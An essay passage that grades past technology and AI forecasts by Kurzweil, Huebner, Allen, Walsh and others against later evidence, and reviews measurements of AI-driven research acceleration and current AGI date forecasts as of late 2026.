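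Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 12 per cent of the statements true, 12 per cent weakly true and 52 per cent plainly false, with the rest weakly false or undecided. An admirer had cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia as proof of the 86 per cent figure. The programmer Dan Luu graded that list and found 7 per cent of the predictions correct.

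| Grader | Year predicted | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Various | 7% |

Vague wording explains much of the gap. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players as pins. He also gave himself credit for displays that project images onto the eye because a few such devices existed and he had not said they would be common. When a prediction was a few years early, he called it essentially correct, arguing that the book's dates stood for decades.

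IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) examines a bold forecast from 2005, when Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the surroundings. Tiny processors were everywhere by 2010, so he could say he was technically right. But read that way, the forecast predicted very little, because cars, washing machines and phones already contained such processors in 2005.

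The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage therefore scores one out of two if graded as two predictions, but zero if graded as one. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that a forecaster could also predict faster laptops, supercomputers and software, and count a single trend as three successes.

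Graders differ in strictness too. Armstrong first marked ten of the 2009 predictions himself and found five at least partly true. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20 per cent. Kurzweil had an interest in a high score, but the volunteers were not a random sample, and some may not have known about products that already existed.

Even getting 30 per cent right would be respectable for specific claims about technology ten years ahead, since most random claims of that kind would fail. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. A proper comparison would need other people's forecasts from 1999 on the same questions, which nobody collected.

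### What Kurzweil got wrong

The volunteers agreed completely on five of the predictions for 2019, and marked all five false. These predictions were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. The volunteers gave one of their best marks to a prediction that people would protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded nearly every move they made. Armstrong thought this would have been far from obvious in 1999.

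Kurzweil's health forecast also failed. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu points out that American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year. It was about 77 in 2001 and about 79 in 2024. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

Even computing power per dollar, his strongest trend, grew more slowly than he expected. He predicted that by 2019, $4,000 in 1999 money (about $6,000 in 2019) would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. A leading consumer graphics processor at the time cost around $1,200 and did about 14 trillion ordinary calculations a second, so $6,000 would have bought five, with less than a two-hundredth of the computing power he predicted. If computing power per dollar doubled every year,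 as he expected, that shortfall would amount to about eight years.

Luu blames Kurzweil's forecasting errors on his habit of studying the shape of a curve and ignoring the engineering behind it. Around 2000, chip designers widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and lecturers were already teaching this to undergraduates.

### Huebner's new dark age

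Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons laboratory, made the most precisely dated forecast of any sceptic. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages from a reference book and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. He fitted a bell-shaped curve to the figures and projected that in 2024 the rate would fall below the highest reached in the Dark Ages, three events a year per billion people.

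Huebner attributed the decline to an economic limit on technology. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States, for example, but it would never be worth the cost. He calculated from his curve that technology had reached 85 per cent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038.

The comparison with the Dark Ages depends on dividing by population. Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a *New Scientist* report, puts the 2005 rate at seven developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. Worldwide, that meant about four developments a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. Even if Huebner's formula were exactly right, the world would have seen about 23 important inventions in 2024, as many as in 1873, the year he identified as the peak. The rate per person is a reasonable guide to how hard inventing has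 become, but the total is a better guide to how fast life changes, because people benefit from inventions whoever makes them.

An exact test would require extending the list to 2024 by the same standards. Huebner's other measure, patents granted to US residents per head, is easier to track. It reached a peak in 1916 and, according to Reason (2005), had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999. In the 2010s it passed the old peak, so it did not follow the bell curve. However, patents are a poor measure of progress, since companies also file them to fend off lawsuits.

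Other research partly supports his view that invention has become harder. Physics World describes work by Russell Funk and colleagues, who scored papers by whether later researchers built on them instead of earlier work or alongside it. A score of 1 means a paper completely displaced earlier work, and −1 means it only consolidated that work. The average in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero. A study of patents by Youn and colleagues, which Vice reports, is more encouraging. Inventors mostly build new technologies by combining existing ones, and each invention becomes a component for later ones. About 40 per cent of new patents merely refine an older combination, a share that has stayed roughly constant for more than a century.

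Huebner was probably right that each advance takes more effort, as Bloom and colleagues also found, but wrong to infer that technological progress was nearly over. He wrote, though, that if the limit on progress lay in the human brain and not in economics, artificial intelligence was one of the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. They wrote that Kurzweil's law was not a law of physics, and that laws like it "will work until they don't". The singularity would require far better software as well as faster hardware. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which they said nobody could write this software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. They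 expected that understanding to come slowly because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves had to rule out three routes to the software: understanding the brain, copying one without fully understanding it, and building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045 but offered little evidence about how fast each was advancing.

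Developers succeeded with the third route more than Allen and Greaves expected. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Their makers do not understand the brain deeply, and they only partly understand the networks they train. Kurzweil had anticipated this in his reply, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), where he said that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does the same things. In the same month, Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can build what they do not understand. He was right, but the method he had in mind was brain scanning, which so far has not been the one that worked.

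It is too early to judge Allen and Greaves's forecast for 2045, but its main premise has failed for a wide range of abilities. The complexity brake may well be real, but it slowed brain science, which AI developers needed much less than the two men assumed.

### Walsh's six arguments

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh made a narrower claim. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, or between 2046 and 2056. What he doubted was a runaway, in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially until it exceeds human intelligence many times over. He gave six reasons:

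- Speed is not intelligence, and a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess.
- Human intelligence is not a special point at which a runaway must begin.
- Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it.
- Each improvement may be smaller than the last.
- Intelligence may have limits, perhaps not far above the human level.
- Some problems are too hard for any computer, however fast it becomes.

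Events have most directly tested the third reason, which Walsh thought one of the strongest. In 2016 he said that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves", and that people had worked hard for every advance in their design. That is no longer entirely true, because AI systems now write most of the code at leading companies and run many of the experiments that lead to their successors. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving the ability to do it therefore still holds in a weaker form, as a gap between doing research and directing it.

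His second reason has held up well but has not supported his conclusion. AI began to speed up AI research before it matched people's general abilities, so the human level was not a special starting point for the feedback. His first reason is true of dogs but less relevant to neural networks, because developers used faster chips to train larger networks that could do new things, not just to run the old ones faster.

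Like Chalmers, Walsh illustrated the fourth reason with gains that halve each time and so add up to a limited total. Recent progress has not shown this steady halving, though it may in the future. The fifth reason remains untested. The sixth is mathematical, so no experiment will overturn it, but a machine could greatly surpass people and still be unable to solve the problems that they cannot solve.

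Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* that he had published similar arguments a year earlier, along with evidence on the other side. He said he leaned towards expecting a singularity. The two could accept much the same list of obstacles and still disagree because nobody had measured how strong they were.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best public models can complete software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing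 code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon chart, examined how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

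The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. The measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company.

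*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* instead attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. It cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the change. METR said it was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders cannot settle the question while the key evidence is missing.

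According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi puts the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025 in which AI research rapidly automates itself. But Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could handle by more than a hundredfold. The same forecast can therefore look too cautious or far too optimistic, depending on which part is checked.

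A twofold speed-up is not yet an intelligence explosion. If the pace stayed at double, Anthropic would make a steady two years of progress every year. No one has measured runaway growth in the wider economy either, and productivity growth remains within its historical range. Believers can fairly point to a feedback loop that most researchers dismissed in 2016, while sceptics can fairly point out that progress has not run away.

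### The dates people give now

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has kept the same forecast for human-level AI for fifteen years. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* recounts that he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001 and accepted its claim that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2028. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still "comfortable" with that forecast in September 2026 and thought it premature to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived.

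Legg means minimal AGI, his term for a system that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do. In an earlier interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expected full AGI to follow three to six years later, covering the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. A system would pass his test for minimal AGI if teams of people with full access to it searched for weak points for months and found none.

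Demis Hassabis, who runs the same company, moved the middle of his forecast range for AGI forward by about four years in ten months. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, suggested about 2030 in May 2026, and said two to three years in October. He also acknowledged that he had used some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. His definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, so his forecast is comparable with Legg's for full AGI, and it is earlier.

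The sceptic Gary Marcus prefers Demis Hassabis's earlier view. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him saying at Davos in January that today's systems were "nowhere near" the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso. Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI and predicts that nobody will build it this decade. This is a better forecast than most sceptics offer, because it has a date and could be proved wrong.

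A forecast by Anthropic can be tested sooner, within months. In 2025 the company said it expected AI systems to match Nobel prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that this forecast would probably be clearly wrong by mid-2027. Redwood predicted that in early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside leading companies and succeed more than half the time at tasks that take an engineer a full day. OpenAI's 35 per cent success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is still below that level, but it rose by 22 percentage points in seven months.

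### Did those who saw the trend foresee its effects?

Kurzweil has always said that the trend is easier to forecast than the details. In his reply to Allen, he compared technology to a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He argued that the cost of computing is likewise predictable, even though nobody knows which company or product will win. The two are less alike than he suggests, since a gas contains vastly more molecules than the world has research projects, and research projects, unlike molecules, can copy one another and run out of money. But if he is right, his theory gives no reason to trust most of his forecasts for 2009 and 2019, which concerned products and habits.

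His most accurate forecasts were about developments that depended on little besides computing power. He said neural networks would be widely used by 2019, which few people would have inferred from the software of 1999. Speech recognition and machine translation also arrived, though later than he expected. Cheaper computing was not enough to produce convincing virtual reality, which also required comfortable headsets and customers who wanted to wear them, or longer lives, which required effective medicines.

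Legg made fewer claims about what would follow. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) quotes him as saying "it's hard to anticipate how exactly this is going to play out". He repeated his date of 2028 but thought practical use of AGI might be decades away, because AI would first have to become cheaper and robots better.

The sceptics do not have a better record on effects. The dark age that Huebner forecast did not come. Walsh expected AI to have a large impact on work and war even without a singularity. That forecast looks sound but is too general to score.

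Kurzweil predicted that most lessons and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. The software existed by then, but people preferred to meet in person, and Armstrong's volunteers marked him wrong. A few months later, the pandemic closed schools and offices, and his forecasts came true for a while because of an event that no one could have predicted from trends in technology.
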